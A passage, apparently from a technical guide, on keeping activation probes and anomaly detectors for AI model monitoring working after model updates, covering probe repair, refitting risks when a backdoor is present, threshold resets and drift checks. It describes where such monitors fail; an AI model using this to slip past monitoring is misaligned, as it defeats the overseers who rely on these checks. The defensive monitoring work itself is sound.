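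In a follow-up test, Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning a map from the new activations to the old ones. For an anomaly detector, a simpler option is to refit it on the new model's activations for the trusted prompts. But if the update introduced a backdoor or another fault that affects those prompts, refitting makes the fault part of the detector's baseline.

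Resetting only the threshold works less well. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all known tools from one detector, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. In a related test that held out an entire domain, they reset the thresholds using 200 unlabelled sessions. This brought the number of alarms back down, but another detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%, because a new threshold can't improve a detector's poor ranking of sessions.

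These checks indicate when a refit is due:

- **Drift in calibration scores.** Because harm is rare, the daily alarm rate is nearly the same as the false positive rate, and tracking it takes no labels. If a monitor normally raises 100 alarms a day, chance moves the count by about 10, so a rise to 150 needs an explanation. Scoring a fresh sample of reviewed normal inputs helps to distinguish drift from an attack.
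- **New languages, tools or input lengths.** Track alarm rates separately for each, since a small group can have a very high rate without moving the total much. Length belongs on the list because Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Before launching a new tool, collect normal examples of its use.
- **A changed model version.** After any change to the weights, rerun the trusted prompts and compare their scores under the old detector before fitting a new one. Read the responses to the prompts whose scores rose most, in case the update changed the model's behaviour as well as its activations.
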